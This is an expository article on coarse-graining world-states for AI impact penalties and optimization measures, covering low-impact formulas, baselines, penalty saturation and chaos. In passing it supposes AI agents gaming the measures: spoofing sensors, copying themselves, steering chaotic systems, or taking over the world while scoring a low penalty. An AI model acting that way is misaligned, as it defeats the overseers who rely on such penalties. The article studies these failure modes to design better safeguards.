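# Coarse-graining outcomes to filter butterfly effects from measures of impact and optimization

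## Why exact descriptions make every action look enormous

Coarse-graining means sorting the complete descriptions of a system into groups and treating every member of a group as the same outcome. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature instead of by the position and velocity of each molecule. In AI safety, the purpose is to help measure how much an agent changes the world, or how far it has pushed the world toward what it wants. Both measures go wrong if they are computed from a fully detailed description of the world, because nearly everything the agent could do, even a minor action, then appears to have an enormous effect.

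A microstate is a description of a system, such as the world, in all the detail the theory allows. A macro-variable is a quantity, such as air pressure or a death rate, that takes the same value in many microstates. A cell is the set of all microstates that share the same values of the chosen macro-variables. For example, three tossed coins have eight microstates, and grouping these by the number of heads gives four cells, which contain one, three, three and one microstates.

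### Impact and optimization

An impact measure is a number for how far an agent's action moves the world from some baseline, whatever the agent wants. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a plain case. An agent earns a reward for getting from one point to another quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody thought of the vase when writing the reward, so the agent walks through it. Subtract something for the difference between the room as it is and the room as it would have been, and the little time saved no longer pays for the vase. An outright ban on irreversible changes would go too far, since an agent that has to make an omelette has to break eggs. The penalty needs to be something that a big enough reward can outweigh. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, accordingly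 write the agent's whole objective as

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the impact penalty and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They keep u bounded, so that no success at the task, however grand, can pay for an unlimited R. The attraction of the scheme is that designers need not list everything the agent should leave alone.

Setting μ is a separate problem. One could start with a μ so large that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which the agent acts may already be dangerous. Current systems show milder versions of this trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask one another for favors, some of which would harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favors cut the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of all favors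 granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed scale with one that is recalibrated as the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. But a better μ does not help if R measures the wrong thing.

R also needs a baseline, meaning the world used for comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein take the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the agent on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine the start signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write X for the event that the signal gets through and ¬X for the event that it does not. Krakovna and colleagues consider three other candidates:

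- The starting state. This goes wrong when the world changes by itself. In their toy sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a diner cannot eat it and thereby change the scene.
- The world in which the agent did nothing throughout. Here an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt may put it back afterwards, because in the baseline the vase broke.
- The world in which the agent skipped only its latest action. This removes the motive to undo the rescue, though the comparison then has to run forward in time to catch delayed effects.

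In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) treat the baseline as one of three separate problems, along with the choice of measure and the quality of the agent's world model. The trouble with exact descriptions arises under all of these baselines.

An optimization measure quantifies how far an outcome, or a distribution of outcomes, has moved up a given preference ordering. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, one can replace this fraction with a default probability,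 the chance of doing at least this well without the agent, which serves as the baseline.

Fine detail inflates this measure too. If a coin is tossed 30 times, the resulting sequence is one of about a billion possibilities. The toss scores 30 bits under a preference ordering that ranks that exact sequence first, and any other sequence would score the same under an ordering that ranked it first. If outcomes are microstates, whatever happens hits a tiny target, and whether that matters depends entirely on the preference ordering. Real preferences lump most microstates together. In Yudkowsky's example, forcing a switch into the position that saves the world radiates a photon of waste heat into space, and nobody cares about the photon. He argues that if people cared as much about the waste heat as about the switch, the second law of thermodynamics would make optimization impossible.

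### No exact world exists both with and without the agent

Comparing exact states causes two problems for impact measures, and grouping states solves one far more easily than the other. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the two together as the fundamental challenge of the approach.

The simpler fault is that the two sets of possible worlds do not overlap. An exact world either contains the running agent or does not. So for every world w, either P(w|X) or P(w|¬X) is zero. Suppose there are only five worlds:

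| World | Agent | What happens | P(w given ¬X) | P(w given X), idle agent | P(w given X), murderous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | dry day | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | off | wet day | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | on | dry day | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | on | wet day | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | on | everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The KL divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions P and Q, is the average of log₂(P(w)/Q(w)) under P. It is zero when P and Q are the same. Here the idle agent's distribution gives positive probability to worlds 3 and 4, which have probability zero under the baseline, so the ratio divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. It is also infinite for the murderous agent, and Armstrong and Levinstein rule out KL divergence for this reason. A bounded measure, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of worlds, also fails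 to separate the agents, because it takes its maximum value of 1 for both.

If we sort the worlds by what happens, 1 and 3 share a cell, 2 and 4 share another, and 5 has its own. The idle agent's distribution over cells is then identical to the baseline's, so its divergence drops to zero, while the murderous agent's divergence stays infinite.

Exact descriptions would make every action look enormous even without chaos, in a universe where small disturbances stayed small, because the state of the agent's own circuits already differs between the worlds being compared. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Low impact* adds that effects also spread, since even a twitching thumb exerts a minute gravitational force on atoms at the far side of the galaxy. Armstrong and Levinstein comment that it hardly matters whether the US president's atoms sit a little to the left of where they would have been. Any grouping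 of outcomes that ignores such shifts and leaves out variables tied directly to the agent removes this problem.

### Small differences do not stay small

Chaos is harder to deal with, because it turns differences in the details that a grouping discards into differences in the macro-variables that it keeps. The doubling map is about the simplest system that shows this. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part: x → 2x mod 1. If x is a position on a circle of circumference 1, each step doubles the gap between any two nearby points. Two points that start 2⁻²⁰ apart, less than a millionth of the circle, are therefore 2⁻²⁰ × 2¹⁹ = 1/2 apart after 19 steps, which is as far apart as two points on the circle can get.

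Suppose one trajectory starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.2 + 2⁻²⁰, and the coarse-graining records only whether the point is in the lower half (below 0.5) or the upper half.

| Step | First point | Second point | Gap | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20000095 | 0.00000095 | lower, lower |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.80098 | 0.00098 | upper, upper |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.63125 | 0.03125 | upper, upper |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.2625 | 0.0625 | lower, lower |
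| 17 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.125 | lower, upper |
| 19 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | upper, lower |

For 16 steps the two histories are the same as far as the cells go. At step 17 they part, although the grouping is as coarse as a grouping can be without being useless. (At step 20 these two points happen to land on the same spot, an accident of choosing an exact power of two. A starting gap of one third of 2⁻²⁰ grows to a third of the circle and stays there for good.)

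The mechanism is easiest to follow in binary. Doubling shifts every digit one place to the left and the map discards whatever crosses the point, so the twentieth digit, which no coarse observer would bother to record, has become the first digit after 19 steps. Starting closer together buys little time. A gap of 2⁻⁴⁰ is a million times smaller than 2⁻²⁰ and takes 39 steps instead of 19. (An observer unsure of the starting point could not have said beforehand which half either point would end in, and one of the proposed remedies builds on that.)

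Weather is the usual real example. In *Predictability*, the talk that gave the butterfly effect its name, Lorenz (1972) asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Contrary to the popular account, he left the question open, though he thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable was overwhelming. In computer simulations, small errors in the broad weather pattern doubled in about three days. Errors in fine structure, such as single clouds, doubled within hours and spread to the broad pattern after a day or so.

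Popular accounts trace the butterfly effect to a three-equation model that Lorenz published in 1963. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that this model has no interacting scales of motion and so cannot be used to answer the question. In that model, as in the doubling map, one can forecast as far ahead as one likes by making the initial error small enough. The 1972 talk drew on a 1969 paper with a stronger claim, that in some fluids the forecast horizon is finite however small the initial error. Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that is good for seven days. Halving the size of its grid boxes adds only three and a half days, because errors in the newly resolved eddies grow twice as fast. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 14 days. Palmer wrote that nobody had shown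 whether the equations of fluid flow behave this way.

Researchers disagree about how small a disturbance can grow to have large effects. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (*Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, 2024) simulated a simplified model of turbulence, with one variable for each size of eddy, and found that the random jostling of molecules is enough to make the largest eddies unpredictable. For air near the ground, their formula gives roughly 17 minutes until an eddy a kilometer across becomes unpredictable. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (*Butterfly effects*, 2024) object that a literal butterfly cannot cause a tornado, because molecular friction damps out so small a disturbance. Palmer's reply, also titled *Butterfly effects* (2024), cites Bandak and colleagues against them. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*,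 2026) find that in their model, a disturbance below the scale of friction first shrinks, often by several orders of magnitude, and then grows exponentially. The literal effect is therefore possible in theory, but the disturbance from the flap may shrink to the level of thermal noise before it starts to grow.

Whether a butterfly can change the weather matters little for impact measures. Pielke and colleagues base their argument on how tiny a flap is, but an agent that moves a robot across a room, or sends a message that makes someone get into a car, acts on a much larger scale. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born. Small actions can also have large effects by other routes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election,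 and Alice wins instead of Bob. They hold that this should still count as low impact, since many small things could have swung such an election.

Lorenz had made a similar point about tornadoes. If a flap of a butterfly's wings can set one off, it can equally well prevent one, and he proposed that over the years such disturbances change the order in which storms come but not how often. Exact comparison measures the counterfactual difference, which is the difference between what happens after an action and what would have happened without it, everything else held fixed. For a flap, that may be an entire tornado. The predictive difference is the change an action makes to the probabilities that a specified observer assigns to outcomes, which is close to zero for a flap.

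### When every action scores the maximum

Overestimating impact can be unsafe, because an agent choosing between actions responds only to differences in U = u − μR. If R has a maximum and every available action already reaches it, the penalty μR saturates at the same constant for all of them, and ranking actions by U gives the same order as ranking them by u alone.

Suppose an agent has a careful plan with u = 0.90 and a reckless one with u = 0.95. Under a working impact measure, the plans might have R = 0.1 and R = 0.9. With μ = 0.5, u − μR is then 0.85 for the careful plan and 0.50 for the reckless one, so the agent chooses the careful plan. Under a saturated measure, both plans have R = 1, the totals are 0.40 and 0.45, and the agent chooses the reckless plan. Raising μ never makes it choose the careful one. If the baseline is doing nothing, which scores zero on both terms, the agent does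 nothing when μ is above 0.95 and takes the reckless plan when μ is below that. If the baseline is instead a world where nobody turned the agent on, even an idle agent has R = 1, so the agent takes the reckless plan at every μ.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same dilemma for chaotic environments: the agent either does not act or is barely restrained. They add that coarser features do not solve this, because the specific weather still shows up in them. Arbital points out that if an agent will rearrange the atmosphere whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason not to create a hurricane where one would be useful to it.

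Krakovna and colleagues observed saturation in an experiment, although it was caused by irreversibility, not chaos. They tested a penalty equal to 1 minus the ease of getting back to the baseline state. In one of their grid worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside, where it can still be moved. Either push makes the exact baseline state unreachable, so both receive the full penalty of 1. The agent took the short path and pushed the box into the corner. The researchers tried eight values of the scaling parameter, from 0.1 to 300, with three baselines, and no combination helped.

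Saturation is visible at once in a small grid world, but it might not be in a capable agent, because it depends on what the agent's model of the world contains. Arbital describes an agent that during training has a crude model in which most actions leave most things untouched, so its penalties differ from action to action and it behaves well. Later it acquires a better model, in which every action affects everything in its future, and the differences between penalties vanish, possibly after the agent has become too intelligent to shut down. Lindner and colleagues also expect the problem to worsen as agents predict better, but they advise against keeping agents ignorant, since an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them.

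Weather models give an idea of how abrupt the change could be. Palmer reports a 2023 comparison by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who ran pairs of forecasts from almost identical starting conditions. When they shrank the initial difference by a factor of 1,000, it grew rapidly in a high-resolution physics-based model but hardly at all in Pangu, an AI forecasting system. An agent that planned with a model like Pangu would conclude that its small disturbances hardly affect the weather. With the physics-based model and the same penalty formula, the same actions would all appear to change the weather drastically.

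Comparing cells, or groups of microstates, instead of single microstates makes the result depend on how the cells are chosen. Every action, even mass murder, scores zero if one cell contains every microstate, and every action scores the maximum again if the cells are too fine. Lindner and colleagues observe that people do not usually mind if an agent changes the weather by moving about but would mind a great deal if it caused a hurricane, though both can result from the same chaotic dynamics. A grouping that separates the two may have to be value-laden, meaning that it depends on what people care about and not on physics alone. This leaves open whether the grouping should be determined by the designers, the limits of what an observer can predict, the agent's abilities, or the structure of the world.

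## Comparing worlds by billions of chosen variables

The most direct way to group outcomes is for the designers to list the macro-variables that count. Armstrong (2012) suggested this in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a blog post asking readers for help with the mathematics, and Armstrong and Levinstein later turned it into a formula. They called the method "twenty billion questions", which gives an idea of how many variables they had in mind. According to Arbital, Armstrong's early suggestions were progress, though critics mostly rejected them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists Armstrong and Levinstein's paper among methods that penalize departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing.

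In the 2012 version, the only action of one AI, the master, is to write the source code for a second, the disciple, which wanders around an open factory without further precautions. The code passes along a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The master's utility rises with the number of paperclips up to a thousand and then stays flat. Before sending the code, the master calculates two probability distributions over future worlds, one if the code arrives and one if it doesn't, and incurs a penalty for the difference. A thousand paperclips is an easy target, so taking over the planet would add almost nothing to the master's utility, and Armstrong hoped that even a small penalty would rule it out.

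### From worlds to cells

Armstrong and Levinstein use a single AI, and X is again the event that its start signal gets through. For any world w, they write V_w for the vector, or ordered list, of the values that all the chosen variables take in w. Two worlds v and w count as equivalent, and so belong to the same cell, when their vectors are equal:

v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

A continuous variable such as air pressure has to be divided into bins first, since hardly any two worlds would agree on its exact value. A cell can contain both worlds with the running agent and worlds without it, so P(V_w|X) and P(V_w|¬X) can both be positive. The penalty is the largest gap between them:

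R = max over w of |P(V_w|X) − P(V_w|¬X)|

Mathematicians call this a maximum norm. Suppose the only two variables are whether the air pressure in Dhaka is low or high and whether the Shanghai stock index falls or rises. One agent makes some paperclips and slightly disturbs the market. Another rigs the exchange so that the index always rises.

| Cell | P given ¬X | P given X, paperclip agent | P given X, rigging agent |
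|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, index falls | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Low pressure, index rises | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| High pressure, index falls | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 |
| High pressure, index rises | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| **R** | | **0.01** | **0.20** |

The formula calculates the two probabilities before subtracting, which matters a great deal in a chaotic world. It also treats any two cells as completely different, even if their vectors disagree in only one place. Armstrong wanted this, and in the comments under his post he compared the alternative to a guard who reports no intruder on any camera, except for camera 5, which is broken.

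The variables also change over time. Armstrong proposed computing the difference at every moment and taking the largest, so that a takeover of the world would count even if the agent later reversed its effects. One commenter objected that a hundred million years from now the world will look very different even if everything goes well, because people will have used the AI for something. The maximum over time would then be high whatever the agent did. They suggested giving later moments exponentially less weight.

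### Which variables to choose

Both lists of examples are deliberately odd. The post mentions the GDP of every country, the sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for traveling circuses and the pesticide used on strawberries. The paper adds the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A variable can be on the list even if nobody cares about it. The hope is that an agent cannot gain great power without disturbing at least one of the variables, and that the designers do not have to guess which. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that the disappearance of our Moon would count as a high impact even for people who did not care about the Moon itself, because of everything else that would change with it.

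The variables should be unrelated because related ones add little. An agent that found a way to avoid disturbing the Shanghai index might avoid disturbing the Hong Kong index the same way, but that method would not work for the weather in Dhaka. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an agent already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains control.

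Armstrong added a harder requirement in the comments. A good variable should be so chaotic that nobody can predict how a small disturbance will affect it, but it should still respond predictably to a large one. He was unsure about the Dow Jones average, because an AI might predict that news of its own successful test would move share prices. The average's volatility might be safer. He called the full set of requirements "a tall order" but did not think it was hopeless.

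Some variables have to stay off the list because they are tied too closely to X. The AI's electricity consumption, for example, would show whether it was running. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the noise. A subtler problem is that people who know the AI is running may behave differently, whatever it does. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box that hides whether it is on, so that any visible effect comes from its decisions and not from its mere existence. Boxes in AI safety usually serve a different purpose, which is to stop an AI from acting.

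The billions of variables only define the cells. The AI estimates R from its own model of the world, so nobody has to measure the variables. The definitions can also be rough. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without an exchange, that wire would carry noise or nothing, but its signal would still sort worlds into cells in the same way with or without the agent. Armstrong made the same point about iron in the upper atmosphere. A slightly wrong definition of "iron" would still pick out something in the air that a misbehaving AI might change.

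Several commenters thought Armstrong was skipping the difficult part. A program's variable is connected to a sensor, and an AI could make the sensor give the required reading without satisfying the condition on the iron. One commenter argued that anyone who could make an AI care about the iron itself would already have solved much of the problem of making it care about what people want. Armstrong agreed that the method would probably fail if the AI had a poor picture of the world, but replied that it requires definitions of physics and position, and that these are strictly easier to give than definitions of human beings and their values. That seems right for iron, but less so for the GDP of every country.

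Defining the variables is easier when the agent acts only through software. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging an agent an insurance premium for each risky action. A contract lists the external things that count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for at least one of these, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot freely and immediately undo the change by itself. The agent's internal reasoning is exempt, much as the AI's electricity consumption is in the older proposal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 tasks for language-model agents, uses no baseline world and counts every change to stored data that the user did not authorize as collateral damage. Both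 approaches use records that somebody has already defined, and neither requires working out what would have happened to the weather.

### Exempting the intended output

A useful AI has to make some difference. If it sends a message O and people act on it, the world will differ from the baseline, and the penalty will count the help as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by adding a second system that sends a random message whenever the AI is off. Any message then has some chance of appearing in the baseline, and the penalty can compare worlds in which the same message went out:

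R = max over w of |P(V_w|X, O) − P(V_w|¬X, O)|

Suppose O is a tip to buy a certain stock. People who receive the tip buy the stock and its price rises, whether the tip came from the AI or from the random source, so this adds nothing to R. If the AI also copies itself onto other computers, R goes up, because this happens only when the AI is on. The exemption closes the other routes by which the AI could influence the world and confines the danger to the contents of O, which the authors say can still be very dangerous.

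A random source would almost never produce a sensible message, so they also consider a chatbot or a human as the stand-in. An AI with no exemption would then do best by imitating the stand-in perfectly, which makes it useless. They avoid this by holding fixed a later sign of success instead of the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. After a year, the operators announce whether the recommended stock outperformed all the others. With a random choice, the probability that they announce success is 1/1,000. The penalty then compares a world in which the AI's advice succeeded with a world in which a random pick was lucky. The AI can make success much more likely, but the resulting world has to resemble one that could have come about by luck.

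Taylor and colleagues (2016) think the proposal's main problem is that it cannot separate the effects people want from side effects. If a system has to build a house with low impact, it may get a better score by keeping the owner out afterward, because living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy. Holding a message fixed does not help, because the output is a house, not a message. They suggest exempting whatever is causally downstream of the finished task, but note that this only roughly matches what people intend, since it would also exempt a later collapse caused by the house's design.

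### What the maximum misses

Adding variables to Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can lower R even when the agent's behaviour does not change. They expected more variables to quickly reduce the agent's chances of finding a loophole, because it would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. But suppose the agent that rigged the stock exchange and scored 0.20 is measured with ten more variables that it does not affect, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Every cell splits into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equal parts, every gap shrinks by the same factor, and R falls to about 0.0002, although the agent rigs the exchange exactly as before.

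In a larger example that is not in the paper, 1,000 independent variables each equal 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 in the baseline, and the agent's action raises the probability of a 1 to 0.6 for every variable. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, each with a baseline probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The cell that changes most is the one where every variable equals 1. Its probability rises to 0.6¹⁰⁰⁰, so R is about 1.4 × 10⁻²²², which is effectively zero.

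Yet the two futures are easy to tell apart. About 500 of the variables equal 1 without the agent and about 600 with it, with a standard deviation of about 16 in either case. The probability that more than 550 equal 1 is 0.0007 without the agent and 0.9993 with it. The difference, 0.9986, is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability for any set of cells and cannot exceed 1. The maximum norm is small because it measures only the largest gap for a single cell, and a broad shift moves very little probability into any one cell.

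Armstrong's 2012 post used a different formula, the sum of |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)| over all cells W, which is twice the total variation distance. The table compares these measures, and two that work variable by variable, for four things an agent might do to the 1,000 variables.

| What the agent does | Largest change in any cell | Total variation distance | Largest change in any one variable's probability | Expected largest gap between the values of a variable |
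|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | almost 1 |
| Shifts every variable from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.4 × 10⁻²²² | 0.9986 | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| Forces one variable to 1 | 9.3 × 10⁻³⁰² | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Forces all variables to 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 | almost 1 |

The maximum norm gives a high score only in the last row, where the agent has forced the whole future into one cell. It can reasonably be used to detect an AI that fixes every detail of the world. But R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell in either distribution, so an agent that took over the world and left a hundred coin-like variables to chance would score less than 10⁻³⁰. The chaotic variables that Armstrong recommended lower R in this way.

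Raising μ would not be enough, because the penalty can also rank actions wrongly. Suppose 999 of the variables are coin tosses and the last records whether anyone is alive. An action that kills everyone but doesn't affect the coins scores 2⁻⁹⁹⁹. An action that kills nobody and shifts ten of the coins from 0.5 to 0.6 scores (1.2¹⁰ − 1) × 2⁻⁹⁹⁹, about five times as much. In reality, killing everyone would disturb many other variables, and the proposal relies on this. But the penalty would still depend on how many coin-like variables were on the list, which has nothing to do with how bad the outcome is.

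The summed difference avoids these faults. Splitting cells can never lower it, so adding variables cannot hide a change that the existing ones show. It also depends less on how the designers divide continuous variables into bins. As the bins get narrower, the maximum norm usually shrinks toward zero, while the summed difference approaches a fixed value. However, the summed difference is too sensitive to tiny changes across many variables. With a billion independent coin-like variables, moving each from 50% to 50.01% produces a total variation distance of about 0.998. The penalty would saturate again, because an agent with a minute but systematic effect on everything would score almost as high as one that had taken over the world. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that softer versions of their maximum could work too, but they do not say which.

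Naiff and Goel restate the proposal variable by variable. They define feature functions φ₁ to φ_N, each of which assigns a number to a state of the world, and measure the distance between a state s and a baseline state b as the expected value of the largest gap:

D = E[max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

This is a different quantity from the penalty it is meant to restate, because it compares the values of variables rather than the probabilities of cells, and it subtracts before averaging. If chance settles the 1,000 variables separately in the two worlds, at least one will almost certainly differ, so D is almost 1 even when the agent does nothing, as the last column of the table shows. Naiff and Goel offer this formula only as an example and leave the choice of distance open. Units matter here too, because if one feature is a stock index in points and another is a death rate in percent, the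 index will nearly always have the largest gap.

Comparing each variable's probabilities separately, as in the fourth column, gives sensible scores in all four rows, but it misses changes in the correlations between variables. Suppose two power grids each fail one year in ten, independently, so that both fail in the same year about once a century. An agent then connects them so that they always fail together. Each grid still fails one year in ten, so neither variable's probabilities change, but both grids now fail in the same year ten times as often.

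### Merging and separating the wrong worlds

Even with a good formula, the cells can be wrong in two ways. Armstrong warned that a grouping might merge worlds that people would find very different, or separate worlds that they would consider virtually the same. A single variable can cause both errors. If the designers record the world's annual death rate in bins one death per thousand people wide, each bin covers eight million deaths in a population of eight billion, so two worlds in the same cell may differ by nearly that many. Two other worlds that differ by one death will be in different cells if the extra death moves the rate into the next bin. Narrowing the bins or adding variables reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

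Naiff and Goel consider overestimating impact safer than underestimating it, because overestimating only restricts the agent more than necessary. This holds only if the cells are coarse enough that the penalty doesn't saturate.

One problem is that the measure treats all different cells as equally different. If the baseline death rate is certain to be 8 per thousand, an action that makes it 9 and an action that makes it 1,000 both move all the probability from one cell to another, so both get the maximum score. Taylor and colleagues describe the proposal with the earth mover's distance, which avoids this problem. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The two actions then score 1 and 992. With more than one variable, though, someone has to decide how to weigh changes in different units,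 such as how many points on the Shanghai index count as much as one death per thousand.

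## Counting only the effects that can be predicted

Even with well-chosen cells, the butterfly effect remains, because any sensible list of macro-variables would include hurricanes and election results. Comparing probabilities instead of events filters it out. If an agent sets off a hurricane that nobody could have foreseen, anyone estimating the probability of a hurricane there beforehand would have given the same estimate with or without the agent.

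### Averaging first and subtracting afterward

In 2012 Armstrong already specified that the AI should estimate the two probabilities before subtracting them. Directly estimating the difference between the two worlds goes wrong when they are chaotic. If Armstrong suspects that the AI will change where a hurricane happens, he knows that the difference is large, even if he has no idea where it will be.

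Suppose the worst hurricane of the season hits one of 20 coastal cities, each with probability 0.05, and the AI's movements have completely scrambled the weather by then. The city hit in the world with the AI is then independent of the city hit in the world without it, so the two cities differ with probability 0.95. But each city's probability of being hit is 0.05 in both worlds, so subtracting the probabilities gives zero for all 20. If the AI instead steers the hurricane into a city of its choice, the cities hit in the two worlds still differ with probability 0.95. Subtracting outcomes before averaging therefore gives the same result for the accident and the attack. Averaging first distinguishes them, because the chosen city's probability rises from 0.05 to 1.

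The general rule is that for any two quantities A and B,

|E[A] − E[B]| ≤ E|A − B|

The left side takes the absolute value after positive and negative differences cancel, whereas the right side takes it before they can. Arbital outlines a penalty like the one on the right, the expected distance between the outcome of the agent's policy and the outcome of doing nothing, and lists chaotic weather among the things that would make it fail.

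The same calculation applies to Armstrong and Levinstein's capricious voter, whose breakfast of apricots, in hindsight, decided the election for Alice. To score the breakfast in advance, suppose that apricots raise the chance of this voter choosing Alice from 50% to 60%, and that the chance of all the other votes being tied is 1 in 10,000. The breakfast then raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000.

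That score depends on what the AI knows. If it had learned that the other votes were tied, the same apricots would raise Alice's chance by ten percentage points. If it had also studied the voter well enough to be certain of the effect, they would raise it by fifty. Armstrong and Levinstein count this dependence as an advantage because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. When chaos or a lack of information makes it hard for the AI to predict whether the world will land in a given cell, the AI will give that cell nearly the same probability with and without X. The advantage shrinks if the AI can steer chaotic systems on purpose.

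### The doubling map with an uncertain start

In the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, a difference can vanish from the probabilities while it is still growing in the world. Take the two trajectories from before, one starting at 0.2 and the other 2⁻²⁰ further along. This time an observer knows only that the start lies in an interval of width 2⁻¹⁰ beginning at 0.2, with every point in it equally likely. If an agent's action shifts the start by 2⁻²⁰, the whole interval moves along by 2⁻²⁰. The old and new intervals overlap except for a sliver at each end, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is the length of one sliver divided by the width of the interval:

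2⁻²⁰ / 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Each step doubles both the sliver and the width, so the ratio stays the same for nine steps. At step 10 the width reaches 1 and the interval covers the circle exactly once. The point could now be anywhere, with or without the action, so the distance drops to zero and stays there. The trajectories are still only a thousandth of the circle apart at that step, and they continue to separate as before.

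| Step | Gap between trajectories | Width of the observer's interval | Total variation distance | Chance that the trajectories are in different halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000095 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.00049 | 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 17 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By step 19 the action has moved the point into the other half of the circle, wherever in the interval it started. The counterfactual difference is as large as it can be. The predictive difference is zero, because the point has an even chance of being in either half whether or not the agent acted. (The drop to exactly zero at step 10 depends on the width being a power of two. With another width and equally sharp edges, the distance stays near 0.001 until about step 20. With a bell-shaped uncertainty of similar width, it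 is practically zero by step 10.)

A better-informed observer can tell the two cases apart for longer, but not much longer. Suppose the observer knows the start to within 2⁻³⁰, about a million times as precisely, and the shift is a third of 2⁻²⁰, which avoids the accidental merging of trajectories at step 20. The two intervals do not overlap at first, so the distance is 1, and it stays at 1 through step 28. By step 30 it is zero. The millionfold gain in precision adds only twenty steps of prediction. The research project AI Impacts gives pinball as an everyday case. If the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers, neither a human nor any AI can plan the next shot. A better player would have to react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

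### Dependence without correlation

The counterfactual and predictive differences correspond to what philosophers call counterfactual and probabilistic dependence. A rooster's crow is a familiar example of probabilistic dependence without counterfactual dependence. It makes sunrise more likely in the next few minutes, but silencing the rooster does not stop the sun from rising. Park (2025) argues in *Causation Beyond Manipulation* that the butterfly effect is the opposite case, counterfactual dependence without probabilistic dependence, and that philosophers had no well-studied examples of it.

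The argument rests on a property called mixing, after the way a drop of ink spreads through a glass of water. Start with all the microstates in which some macro-event A happens and let each evolve. In a mixing system this region stretches into ever finer filaments until it runs evenly through the whole space of possible states. For any later macro-event B,

P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t → ∞

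so that in the long run knowing about A is no help in predicting B. Park holds the rest of the atmosphere exactly fixed and varies only the precise motion of the butterfly. Even then, the motions that lead to a tornado and those that do not lie so finely interleaved that the same share of flaps and of non-flaps ends in a tornado.

Changing almost anything in the distant past therefore amounts to rolling the dice again. A tornado at one particular place and time is so improbable that a second roll would almost certainly not produce it. So if a butterfly flapped and a tornado later struck, the tornado would very probably not have happened without the flap, even though the flap did not make it any more likely. An exact impact measure would count the tornado as an effect of the agent's action, along with nearly every other rare event that came long enough after it.

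Park compares this with someone who sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze does not change the tornado's probability either, but in this case that is because the tornado arrives no matter how the person sneezes. A predictive impact measure gives zero in both cases because it cannot distinguish having no effect from having an effect that nobody could have foreseen.

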